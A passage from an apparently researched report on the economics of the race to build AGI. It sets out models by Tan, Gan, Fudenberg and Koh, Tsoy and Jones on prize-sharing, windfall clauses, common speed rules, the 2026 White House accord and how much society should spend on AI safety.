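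*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows the effect of making the danger private. In its race game, a developer that cuts corners risks its own winnings but not its rival's. If each developer must be either always safe or always unsafe, mutual safety is stable once the risk reaches 51.5 percent. Above 92.1 percent, safety is the better choice even against an unsafe rival. In Tan's model, a shared risk can never have that effect, however large the loss.

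### Sharing the prize

The other remedy in Tan's paper is to give the follower more of the value. The share that raises the preemption threshold to the level at which the two developers gain together is

S = (1 − p)D / (I + 2(1 − p)D),

which is 500/1,100, or about 45 percent, in the example. At that share the preemption and break-even thresholds are both $2,200 billion, so the suicide region disappears.

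Sharing the prize works better than a fixed penalty when developers overestimate what AGI is worth. With an equal split, a developer gains nothing by going first, however large it thinks the prize is. Even a 47 percent share for the follower would raise the preemption threshold to about $3,300 billion, enough to stop the developer that believes the prize is worth $3,000 billion. Developers could also combine sharing with a penalty. If the follower received 30 percent, a $680 billion penalty would deter preemption as much as a $2,000 billion penalty does alone.

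Tan suggests that a windfall clause could do the sharing. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise early on to donate part of any extremely large profits. The rate rises with profit, as in a progressive income tax. A company would owe nothing on profit up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profit between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent on profit between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that. The table applies these rates to one developer's possible yearly profits, measured against today's world output.

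| Outcome for one developer | Yearly profit | Donation | Portion donated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious case | $0.34 trillion | $2 billion | Under 1% |
| Favourable case | $12 trillion | $2.2 trillion | 18% |
| No rivals at all | $28.5 trillion | $10.4 trillion | 37% |

Even the developer with no rivals would donate less than the 45 percent that Tan's example requires, and in the cautious case the clause would hardly affect the race. The money would also go to good causes rather than to the losing developer. This makes the clause a weaker substitute for S than Tan implies, but it isn't a flaw in the proposal, because O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause mainly to spread AI's benefits and help people who lose their jobs.

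The clause can still make the race safer if developers care about where the money goes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add it to Armstrong's model. Take the two developers with an enmity of 0.9, and suppose each promises to donate half of its winnings. Both value a donated dollar at 80 cents, whoever gives it. The payoffs from a safe AI are then

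winner: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9,
loser: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45.

Losing is now half as good as winning, so enmity has effectively fallen from 0.9 to 0.5. The chance of a disaster falls from 44 percent to zero, and each developer's expected payoff rises from about 0.31 to 0.68, even though the winner gives away half the prize. If the developers saw no value in the donations, enmity would stay at 0.9 and the clause would have no effect.

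Bova and colleagues suggest that the promise should take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that nobody gives up an advantage by signing first. They find that developers gain more from signing when the race is more dangerous, and that they usually have no reason to withdraw after learning who is ahead. A leader so far ahead that it would take full precautions anyway does have a reason, because the promise only costs it money.

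O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American law allows such a promise, because courts judge a company's decision by what it expected at the time. They compare the promise to the share options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which seemed reasonable then and later earned him $5.3 billion. For a company with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, they estimate the promise's present cost at about $650 million, though discounting at their 10 percent rate from 2019 gives about $1.1 billion. Either amount is small for a large company. But directors who thought a giant prize was likely would also expect to make a giant donation. That expectation weakens the legal argument and makes them less willing to sign.

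O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing the profits might be better overall, but point out that a clause needs only the companies' consent and can spread the money across borders. They also worry that companies would escape their promises through loopholes or creative accounting. A company rich enough to owe trillions might also be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

### A matchmaker between developers

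Liability needs an authority that can force developers to pay, and no such authority covers the whole world. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary alternative. A matchmaker would help pairs of developers share computing power, data and some research, which they find hard to arrange on their own. It would charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on safety research.

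Cooperation speeds up both developers, which brings deployment closer and leaves less time for safety research. Kapelko sets the fee equal to the extra harm expected from this. Developers should be willing to pay the fee if it is less than both their gain from the deal and the cost of arranging the deal themselves. A pair could try to avoid the fee on its next deal, but the matchmaker would exclude that pair from future deals.

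Kapelko expects the gains to comfortably exceed any reasonable fee, but they may not when the danger is large. Suppose a deal raises each developer's value by 5 percent, from $600 billion to $630 billion, for a combined gain of $60 billion. If values normally grow by 20 percent a year, the deal brings deployment forward by about three months. If a year of safety research would save each developer $175 billion in expected losses, those three months cost the two of them $87.5 billion. The fee is then larger than the gain, and neither would join. With these numbers, a deal is worthwhile only if AGI is worth more than $875 billion to each developer. A developer that believed AGI was worth $3,000 billion to it would pay, so an inflated valuation would help to fund safety.

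The research is supposed to raise p until the suicide region disappears. Tan's paper gives the wrong condition for when the region exists, and Kapelko corrects it to

(1 − p)D > IS / (1 − 2S).

If the follower gets 30 percent of the prize, the region in the example closes once AGI is 92.5 percent likely to be safe. If the follower gets nothing, the region never closes completely while any risk remains. The matchmaker therefore works much better when developers already share some of the prize.

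The scheme's greatest weakness is that safety research can also make AI more capable. If too much of the matchmaker's research does this, each deal speeds up the race more than it improves safety. Kapelko would therefore fund only projects that a public test shows to have little effect on capabilities, but accepts that no reliable test yet exists for some kinds of research. Government AI programmes could also stay outside the scheme. A common rule limiting every developer's speed would cover them, but it would need the kind of authority that the matchmaker is meant to do without.

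## How competition for the prize sets spending and speed

Long before a developer decides whether to deploy AGI, it must choose how much to spend on the race and how fast to work. Both choices depend on the prize it expects and on what its rivals do.

Economists often study such choices with a simple contest, in which each rival's chance of winning equals its share of everything the rivals spend, and losers don't get their money back. If N rivals compete for a prize V, each spends

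V × (N − 1) / N².

With three developers and a prize of $4 trillion, each spends $0.89 trillion. Spending another $10 billion would then raise a developer's chance of winning by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $10 billion, so no developer gains by spending more. Each has a one-in-three chance of winning, so its average gain is $1.33 trillion minus $0.89 trillion, or $0.44 trillion.

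If the prize is still $4 trillion but all three rivals believe it is $12 trillion, each spends $2.67 trillion and expects to gain $1.33 trillion, but on average loses $1.33 trillion. Together they spend $8 trillion competing for $4 trillion. With three rivals, a shared overestimate of more than 50 percent turns the average gain into a loss, and with ten rivals the threshold falls to about 11 percent.

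If only one developer makes the mistake, its rivals bear most of the resulting loss. Suppose one developer believes the prize is worth $12 trillion, while the other two know its true value and can see how hard the first will compete.

| What the developers believe | Spending | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| All know the prize is $4 trillion | $0.89 trillion each | Gain of $0.44 trillion each |
| All believe it is $12 trillion | $2.67 trillion each | Loss of $1.33 trillion each |
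| One believes it is $12 trillion | $2.45 trillion by the optimist, $0.49 trillion by each of the others | Gain of $0.41 trillion for the optimist, $0.08 trillion for each of the others |

The optimistic developer deters its rivals, wins 71 percent of the time and does almost as well as if it had known the prize's true value. Competition may therefore do little to correct a developer whose valuation is far too high, at least until its rivals come to share that valuation.

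The contest model overstates the losses in one respect, because a data centre earns money from customers whether or not its owner wins the race. The model also leaves out the danger of going too fast.

### Adding danger to the race

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, includes that danger in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. His model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer's computing power doubles every six months, and the developer divides it among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes its models more powerful. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the developer chooses a share for capability research that stays fixed throughout the period.

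Four times as much compute only doubles the pace of capability research. But better models speed up the research, so the same compute produces progress ten times as fast by the end of the takeoff as at the start. If a developer puts half of its compute into capability research, the takeoff takes 18 months, and the second half of the progress happens in the last three months.

The monthly hazard is

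(danger of having a model this capable + danger of training a better one) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research reduces the hazard at every later stage by about 64 percent. A developer that slows down therefore reaches each stage knowing more about safety, but it also spends longer there. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge matters more. If safety research taught nobody anything, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow anyone down.

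Each developer tries to maximise

chance that no catastrophe occurs × discount for waiting × (base value + chance of winning × prize).

The base value is what a developer is worth if everyone survives, whether or not it wins. A catastrophe at any developer destroys every developer's payoff. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a given rival by about 1.08, so a one-year lead over two otherwise equal rivals raises its chance of winning from 33 to 55 percent.

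Suppose that three evenly matched developers each have a base value of $1 trillion and compete for a prize of $3 trillion. Each one's stake is its base value plus a one-in-three chance at the prize, or $2 trillion. If one of them takes an extra month, its chance of winning falls by 1.67 percentage points, which costs it $50 billion. Waiting a month for its payoff costs another $5 billion at Gan's discount rate of 3 percent a year. The total cost of the delay is $55 billion, or 2.75 percent of its stake.

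In return, the developer makes its own research safer, but that research causes only a third of the industry's danger. For the delay to be worthwhile, a month's slowdown by all three would have to reduce the hazard by three times 2.75 percent, or 8.25 percent. In general, the hazard reduction that a racing developer requires is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much arriving early improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake, including all the base values. Here that is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. At a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, such a reduction would lower the chance to about 73 percent. Racing developers therefore turn down a month of delay that would save the world about one time in 50.

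A common rule slows every developer equally, so nobody's odds of winning change. Together, the developers also count all of the danger, instead of the third that each counts alone. They accept a month of delay if it reduces the hazard by as little as 0.25 percent.

| Case | Hazard reduction required for a month of delay | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
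|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each developer counts all the danger from its own research | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, because speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the last row is the best one for the developers. It does not account for what customers lose by waiting for better AI or the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

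A research share of 0.06 percent still leaves room for capability research, because after 69 months each developer would have almost 2,900 times as much compute as at the start. Gan assumes that this growth continues whatever developers do, which is doubtful if better models are the main reason to buy more chips. He also considers a rule that may delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year. Developers then use 7.7 percent of their compute for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent. The improvement is smaller, but it is much easier to imagine governments adopting such a rule.

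### How much of the race the prize explains

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Racing developers fall short of it because they compete for the prize and because each ignores most of the danger its research creates for the others. The share of the gap attributed to competition depends on which cause Gan removes first.

If he removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If he first makes each developer count all the danger from its own research, the chance falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the effects of the two causes multiply. A developer that counts only a third of the danger from its own research needs three times as much added safety to justify risking each dollar of the prize. Neither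 order is more correct, so the average of the two figures, 65 percent, is a fairer summary of the contest's effect than 91 percent.

All of these results rest on scenario assumptions. The 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers use half of their compute for capability research, and sets κ to produce that share. Gan therefore attributes to the contest whatever speed the other forces can't explain. The model shows how a prize could produce a fast race, but it is not evidence that real developers are racing for this reason.

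The results depend heavily on how dangerous racing is assumed to be. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, a common rule yields an improvement of only 21 points, and the contest explains an average of 44 percent of that gap. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 percent. Below about 12 percent, developers in the model would put more than half of their compute into capability research even without a contest, because they are impatient and ignore the danger to each other. The surveys probably understate the danger of an 18-month takeoff, since they don't assume that one happens. Still, someone who thinks the danger is small should attribute much less of the race to the prize.

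### What an inflated prize does to speed

If developers overestimate the prize and their base value by the same factor, their choices in Gan's model don't change. Multiplying both by ten raises the cost of losing ground from $50 billion to $500 billion, but it also raises the value that a catastrophe would destroy from $2 trillion to $20 trillion, so the cost is still 2.5 percent of that value. Compute has no price in Gan's model, so a developer risks only the fortune it has overestimated. The spending contest differs because developers pay real dollars to pursue the overestimated prize.

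Overestimating the prize alone does speed up the race. The following calculation is this report's own and uses Gan's formula. If developers believe that the prize is $9 trillion instead of $3 trillion, while the base value stays at $1 trillion, the prize's share of everything at stake rises from 0.50 to 0.75. The required hazard reduction rises from about 8.3 percent a month to

3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.75 = 12 percent.

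Gan tests prize shares of 0.25 and 0.75 while keeping κ fixed. He doesn't discuss mistaken valuations, but his results show what developers would do if they believed the prize was smaller or larger.

| Prize developers believe in | Prize's share of everything at stake | Hazard reduction required | Compute for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 0.25 | 4.5% | 8.4% | 49% |
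| $3 trillion | 0.50 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| $9 trillion | 0.75 | 12% | 95% | 81% |

Raising the prize from $3 trillion to $9 trillion adds only 6 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, because developers soon run out of compute to move into research. Even an infinite prize would raise the required reduction to only 15.75 percent. But if the prize is $1 trillion and developers believe it is $3 trillion, their mistake raises the chance of catastrophe from 49 to 75 percent. An inflated valuation is therefore most harmful when developers would otherwise race fairly slowly.

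A labour-replacement valuation mainly inflates the prize, because it attaches the enormous number to owning AGI and not to the business a losing developer would have left. Executives could also lose their own lives in a catastrophe, and adding up the world's wages doesn't make them value their lives more. However, an investor who expects every leading developer to get rich from AGI inflates the base value as well. If developers overestimated only the base value, the race would slow down.

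### More developers, or shared research

In Gan's model, going from two developers to four raises the share of compute each uses for capability research from 11 to 95 percent, and the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 81 percent. This happens because each developer has more rivals to take the prize from and takes a smaller share of the danger into account. This version of the model assumes that the total danger when everyone moves at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each extra developer adds its own danger instead, developers may slow down as more of them join, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for up to five developers.

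*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, a larger part of it goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, for much the same reason as in Tan's "suicide region". A developer with an inflated valuation might still expect to gain when the number of firms is well above that threshold.

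In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. As UChicago Harris (2026) explains in a summary of the paper, extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each can do more safety research alongside its capability research. Limits on computing power could then make AGI less safe. UChicago Harris also suggests that a government project focused on safety might encourage private developers to be more careful.

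Gan finds that open publication could slow developers as much as a common rule. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, all would work from the same research and none could get ahead. Any developer that sped up the research would also make everyone's AI more dangerous, including its own, so it would have a reason to take all of that danger into account.

Today's open-weight models are a weak substitute for immediate publication, because a finished model doesn't include everything its developer learned while building it. They also come out late, and in Gan's formula even a three-month lead improves a developer's odds against a rival by about 25 percent. Immediate publication would, however, give findings to foreign developers, which Gan leaves out. He also counts only catastrophes in which AI fails or escapes control, so his result excludes the risk that someone deliberately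 uses published research to cause harm.

Publication might also shrink the prize, because developers that all had the same technology would probably compete away most of the profit. Gan assumes that the prize stays the same size and that chance decides who gets it. A smaller prize would further weaken developers' reason to race, and also investors' reason to fund the research.

### Restraint by one developer

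In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that leading developers increasingly agreed that AI development might soon need to slow down, but that any developer slowing down alone would fall too far behind. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition asking the American government to support an international way to limit the speed of development. By September, according to Fudenberg and Koh, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown to let safety research catch up, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had voiced support.

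Gan's model shows why a company might ask for a common rule and still keep racing. If one of the three developers alone cuts its capability research to the 0.06 percent that a common rule would require, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would bring.

Gan's payoff formula converts these results into each developer's expected payoff, assuming a base value of $1 trillion and a prize of $3 trillion.

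| Case | Developer that slows down first | Each rival |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | $0.48 trillion | $0.48 trillion |
| One slows down alone | $0.38 trillion | $1.01 trillion |
| A common rule binds all three | $1.6 trillion | $1.6 trillion |

The careful developer loses a fifth of its payoff, while its rivals' payoffs more than double because they are more likely to survive and have one fewer serious competitor. An 18-point fall in the chance of catastrophe is an enormous benefit to society, so a developer that cared enough about people outside the company might slow down alone. But its shareholders would bear the loss, and almost all of the benefit would go to others.

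Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues have a more optimistic model, in which a firm that can convincingly commit to being more careful leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Gan finds that rivals' response to a small slowdown by one developer depends on the size of the prize. With three developers, rivals also slow down if the prize is more than three times the base value, because a developer that is already more likely to win has more to lose in a catastrophe. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. In his main example, the prize is exactly at this threshold, so a small slowdown by one developer has no effect on the others.

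### Restraint that lasts without a government

Each developer in Gan's model chooses its speed once, so it can't promise to slow down only for as long as its rivals do. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can make this promise. Both move at the pace of safety research, and each threatens to race forever if the other goes faster. When the hazard is moderate, this threat deters both firms from racing whenever they are better off moving slowly together than racing together.

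Racing can also sustain itself at the same level of danger. In one of their examples, a firm with a small lead can either race or slow down for a while to let safety research keep up. If its rival will race regardless, slowing down earns 0.3396 per unit of current profit and racing earns 0.3448, so the firm races for 1.5 percent more profit. Two evenly matched firms that trusted each other to hold back would each earn 0.40. Beliefs about the rival's intentions therefore matter a great deal, and each firm has a reason to make its own restraint visible.

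Some evidence suggests that people respond to rivals in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a rival's unsafe choice in one round strongly predicted a player's unsafe choice in the next, while the player's own previous choice had little predictive value by itself. A short game is a weak guide to how companies behave over several years, but the result supports the idea that each side's restraint depends on the other's.

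The longer capabilities stay hidden, the more they weaken the threat. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and a rival takes six months to notice new capabilities, a firm that secretly races will gain a lead of three months' full-speed progress before its rival reacts. It may keep that lead for good. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms let outside evaluators, such as METR, follow their internal research.

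An inflated prize makes restraint more fragile only if it exaggerates the advantage of being ahead, as in Gan's model, so multiplying all profits by ten has no effect. In the earlier example with a hazard of 0.9, restraint became impossible when both firms overestimated by 50 percent how fast profit grows with their own progress. If they overestimate it by just 10 percent, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that the longest detection delay at which restraint is still possible falls by about 40 percent. Firms that overestimate the value of a lead therefore need to watch each other much more closely to maintain restraint.

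In the model, faster safety research and more patient firms both make restraint easier. But a race is still possible even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms' top speed.

A common rule would make developers less dependent on each other's good intentions, but it would need the same monitoring, because any developer that secretly broke it would improve its odds of winning. IFP, an American think tank, proposes a policy that would apply only once automated AI research became dangerous enough, and would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to serving customers or improving safety. Under Gan's common rule, developers would similarly move compute from capability research to customers. Rivals that agree to limit research may also face questions under competition law, though Gan argues that regulators can distinguish a safety limit from an agreement on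 prices or output.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, and have an internal team check that these controls work. It should also hire an independent auditor to check the controls again, and make a committee of independent directors responsible for ensuring that the company fixes any problems.

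The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei said that how to address AI's risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves.

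Because the accord doesn't limit speed, a developer in Gan's model still rejects any month of delay that reduces the hazard by less than 8.3 percent. Making the four layers law, which the accord mentions as a possibility, wouldn't change this. A pledge to go slower wouldn't hold unless it bound every developer, since each would gain by breaking it.

The accord could still reduce the danger if it led companies to do more or better safety research. If every developer raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Developers would lose some of the benefit by moving all their remaining compute into capability research, leaving none for customers. If they did the same amount of safety research and also followed a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4 percent.

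Better safety research has a similar drawback. If it became 25 percent more productive and developers kept their original speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 percent. But developers would respond to the lower danger by racing faster, which would raise the chance to 66 percent. These numbers depend on Gan's scenario, and he doesn't model how well audits work.

The external auditors could do more good in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where restraint depends on firms knowing what their rivals have built. For that, an auditor would have to tell the other companies when one was pulling ahead. The accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so a developer could pass every check and still speed up in secret.

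## How far safety effort falls short, and why

In Gan's model of the race, developers always put 5 percent of their compute into safety research and choose only how fast to go. Real developers also decide how careful to be, and overvaluing AGI is only one reason they may not be careful enough. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people, so even a developer that valued AGI correctly would have too little reason to prevent one.

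### Weighing a precaution against the prize

A simple model separates these two causes. Suppose that a developer wins the race with probability q, and that winning is worth V to it. With probability h there is a catastrophe, which destroys the prize and costs the developer a further d. The developer tries to maximise

(1 − h) × q × V − h × d.

Now consider a precaution that lowers the chance of catastrophe by Δh but takes time, which lowers the chance of winning by Δq. The lower risk is worth Δh × (qV + d) to the developer, because a catastrophe would cost it both its expected prize and d. The lost ground costs it (1 − h) × Δq × V, because winning is only worth something if there is no catastrophe. Dividing both by V, the precaution is worthwhile if

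Δh × (q + d/V) > (1 − h) × Δq.

The developer therefore gives each point of risk reduction a weight of q + d/V. A larger prize, V, makes winning more valuable but also increases what a catastrophe would destroy, and these two effects cancel. The size of the prize affects safety only by making the developer's other losses, d, smaller in comparison, so it has no effect if d is zero.

Suppose the developer has a one-in-three chance of winning and that d is $2 trillion, which might include its existing business and the value its staff put on their own lives. If the prize is $4 trillion, the weight is 1/3 + 2/4, or 0.83. If the developer believes the prize is $12 trillion, the weight falls to 0.50.

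A planner acting for everyone would count much more harm, say $100 trillion, and wouldn't care which developer won. The planner's weight is 1 + 100/4, or 26. The table's last column assumes a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. It also counts the full cost of falling behind as a loss to the planner, although society loses nothing when a rival wins the same prize.

| Who decides | Weight on risk reduction | Cut in risk needed to give up one point of the chance of winning |
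|---|---|---|
| Developer that believes the prize is $12 trillion | 0.50 | 1.8 points |
| Developer that knows the prize is $4 trillion | 0.83 | 1.08 points |
| Planner | 26 | 0.035 points |

A precaution that lowers the risk by 1.5 percentage points and the chance of winning by one point would gain the well-informed developer about $13 billion. The mistaken developer would expect to lose $20 billion and reject it. So the valuation can determine whether a developer takes a fairly large precaution. But both developers would reject a precaution that saved the world one time in 100, while the planner would accept one that saved it one time in 2,900. Correcting the valuation reduces the developer's demands from 52 times the planner's to 31 times, so most of the gap remains.

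An inflated prize weakens a developer's caution more if the developer cares about other people. If a developer treated the whole $100 trillion as its own loss, its weight would fall by about two thirds, from 25.3 at the true prize to 8.7 at the inflated one, compared with a fall of 40 percent for a selfish developer.

### Safety that costs money

Some safety work takes money but hardly any time. While training continues, a developer can hire more people to attack its models in search of weaknesses, or pay outside researchers to study them. Such a precaution is worthwhile if Δh × (qV + d) is more than its price. The developer spends more when the prize is larger, because it has more to protect.

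With the same numbers, a one-point cut in the risk is worth $33 billion to a developer that knows the prize is $4 trillion and $60 billion to one that mistakenly believes it is $12 trillion. The planner would pay $1,040 billion for the same cut. Overestimating the prize therefore moves the developer's valuation slightly closer to the planner's, but it is still far too low.

Anyone who blames the giant valuations for poor safety therefore has to show that safety work slows developers down. Waiting for test results clearly does, but the effect of giving computing power to safety researchers varies. A developer with idle chips can spare them with little effect on its other work, while one that is short of chips has to take them from customers or from its next model.

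### When customers want safer models

Developers also have a commercial reason to make their products safer, which the simple model leaves out. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies this incentive using the example of competing travel agencies that all use one company's AI as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Each agency can reduce such accidents by training the model further on its own data or by paying the AI company more for a safer model.

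In the model, the AI company first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies then choose how much training to add, and after that they compete for customers. Accidents become rarer as safety data grows. The AI company's training helps every agency, but it suits each agency's needs less well than the agency's own data.

Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from the others, whose losses it ignores. For example, if five agencies offer similar services (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the safety data halves the number of accidents, Tsoy's formulas imply a level of safety about 1.9 times the one that would maximise the industry's profit.

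The AI company may invest too little in safety because it bargains with one agency at a time and receives only part of the benefit. If it has half of the bargaining power and each agency pays a flat subscription, it does about a quarter as much safety training as would be best for the industry. This assumes that quadrupling the company's data only doubles the data's usefulness to an agency, and that agencies also do some training themselves. If agencies pay by the token, as most of Anthropic's customers in effect do, the AI company does only about an eighth as much. But the agencies make up the difference with their own training, so in this example safety becomes more expensive and accidents don't increase.

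Tsoy also finds that minimum safety standards never reduce total investment, although very strict ones could make the AI too expensive to use or drive its developer out of the market. Subsidies avoid this problem but need public money.

These results apply to mistakes that customers notice and can put a price on. Tsoy leaves out catastrophes and assumes that the AI gives no agency enough of an advantage to drive out its competitors, an assumption that hardly fits AGI. The model also has only one AI company, so it can't show what happens when developers race. Even its standard for "market welfare" excludes the direct harm accidents do to consumers. The model does give a good reason to expect developers to fix unreliable chatbots without being forced to, but no customer can offer a higher fee for preventing a catastrophe that would mostly harm people outside the deal.

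### How much would be worth spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates what society as a whole should be willing to pay. He starts from the value American government agencies put on preventing a death, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

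Jones calculates how much of GDP people should spend each year to reduce the risk from AI before the danger arrives. In his main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and the danger comes after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it, and each further dollar achieves less than the one before. The example gives no value to future generations.

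| Change to the example | Share of GDP worth spending each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| The risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| The risk starts at 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can eliminate at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| People also value a future population as large as today's | 29.5% | 0.56% |

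Spending is worthwhile at all only if

effectiveness × years × value of the avoidable risk > 1,

where effectiveness is the share of the avoidable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate. In the main example, after allowing for age and the ten-year wait, avoiding the risk is worth about 0.6 years of GDP, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the risk were only 0.1 percent, the left side would be 0.3 and the right amount to spend would be nothing.

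Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2 percent. On average, it was worth spending 8.1 percent of GDP to reduce the risk. In 65 percent of the simulations it was worth spending at least 1 percent of GDP, and in 33 percent it wasn't worth spending anything.

The value of the lives at stake is better supported than the other half of this calculation, the effect of spending on risk. Nobody has measured how much of the risk a year's GDP would eliminate, so Jones chose a wide range. His main result implies spending more than $4 trillion a year in the United States alone, and it's hard to imagine safety researchers using that much money well within a few years. He also takes AI development as given, so he doesn't ask whether slowing down would cost less. But the case for spending at least 1 percent of GDP, or about $300 billion a year,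 holds under many quite pessimistic assumptions.

Jones's figure of $10 million per life also suggests that the $100 trillion of harm in the earlier example is far too low. At that value, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. With that much harm, the planner's weight would be 851 instead of 26, and correcting the developer's valuation would close even less of the gap.

Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) supports a similar conclusion. It finds that a planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid even a risk at the very bottom of the range of experts' estimates. This measures the most that guaranteed safety would be worth, whereas Jones estimates how much to spend on safety work that may achieve little. Growiec and Prettner call the underinvestment "colossal", partly because only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications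 are about safety, but a share of publications can't be compared with a share of consumption, so this doesn't measure the size of the gap.

Jones thinks that AI developers' actions have huge effects on others and that leaving the outcome to the market is almost certainly inefficient. He asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research. Such a tax could fund safety work even if developers gave it little weight.

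### What more safety compute could achieve

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks how a regulator should divide one developer's compute during almost the same 18-month takeoff as in his racing model. At full speed, the developer again uses half its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and the rest for customers. The regulator tries to minimise the chance of a catastrophe without delaying any stage of progress by more than a year. It also caps the AI services that customers lose. In the main case, the cap is 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth.

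| Rule | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed, with 5 percent of compute for safety | 75% |
| 14.8 percent for safety throughout, with customers giving up the extra compute | 58% |
| Over a third for safety at first, falling to 5 percent, with customers giving up the extra | 51% |
| Customers may lose 34.5 percent of services, and capability research may also slow down | 34% |
| Customers may lose 69.1 percent of services, and capability research may also slow down | 21% |

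Tripling safety's share of compute makes safety research only about 36 percent more productive, because half of what developers learn about safety needs no dedicated compute and the rest has diminishing returns. Early safety work brings more benefit for the compute it diverts. What researchers learn at the start reduces the danger at every later stage, and developers still have few chips then, so even a large share takes few away from customers. If compute doubles every six months, a third of the chips at the start equals about 4 percent of the chips 18 months later.

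If full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent. With either starting risk, it seems that a developer in this scenario could be much safer without slowing capability research or falling behind.

After the takeoff, the developer no longer needs chips for capability research. If customers can use those chips straight away, finishing the takeoff early is valuable, so the extra chips for safety should come from customers during the takeoff. If the chips are poorly suited to serving customers, finishing early is less valuable, and capability research should give up some chips too.

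The answer also changes if capability research uses more than 64 percent of compute, because a small cut then causes little delay. Anthropic's accounts suggest that this may already be true. Gan calculates from its prospectus that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from at most 38 percent in 2025. The remaining 73 percent or more includes free users and Anthropic's own use of its models, so research might still be below 64 percent.

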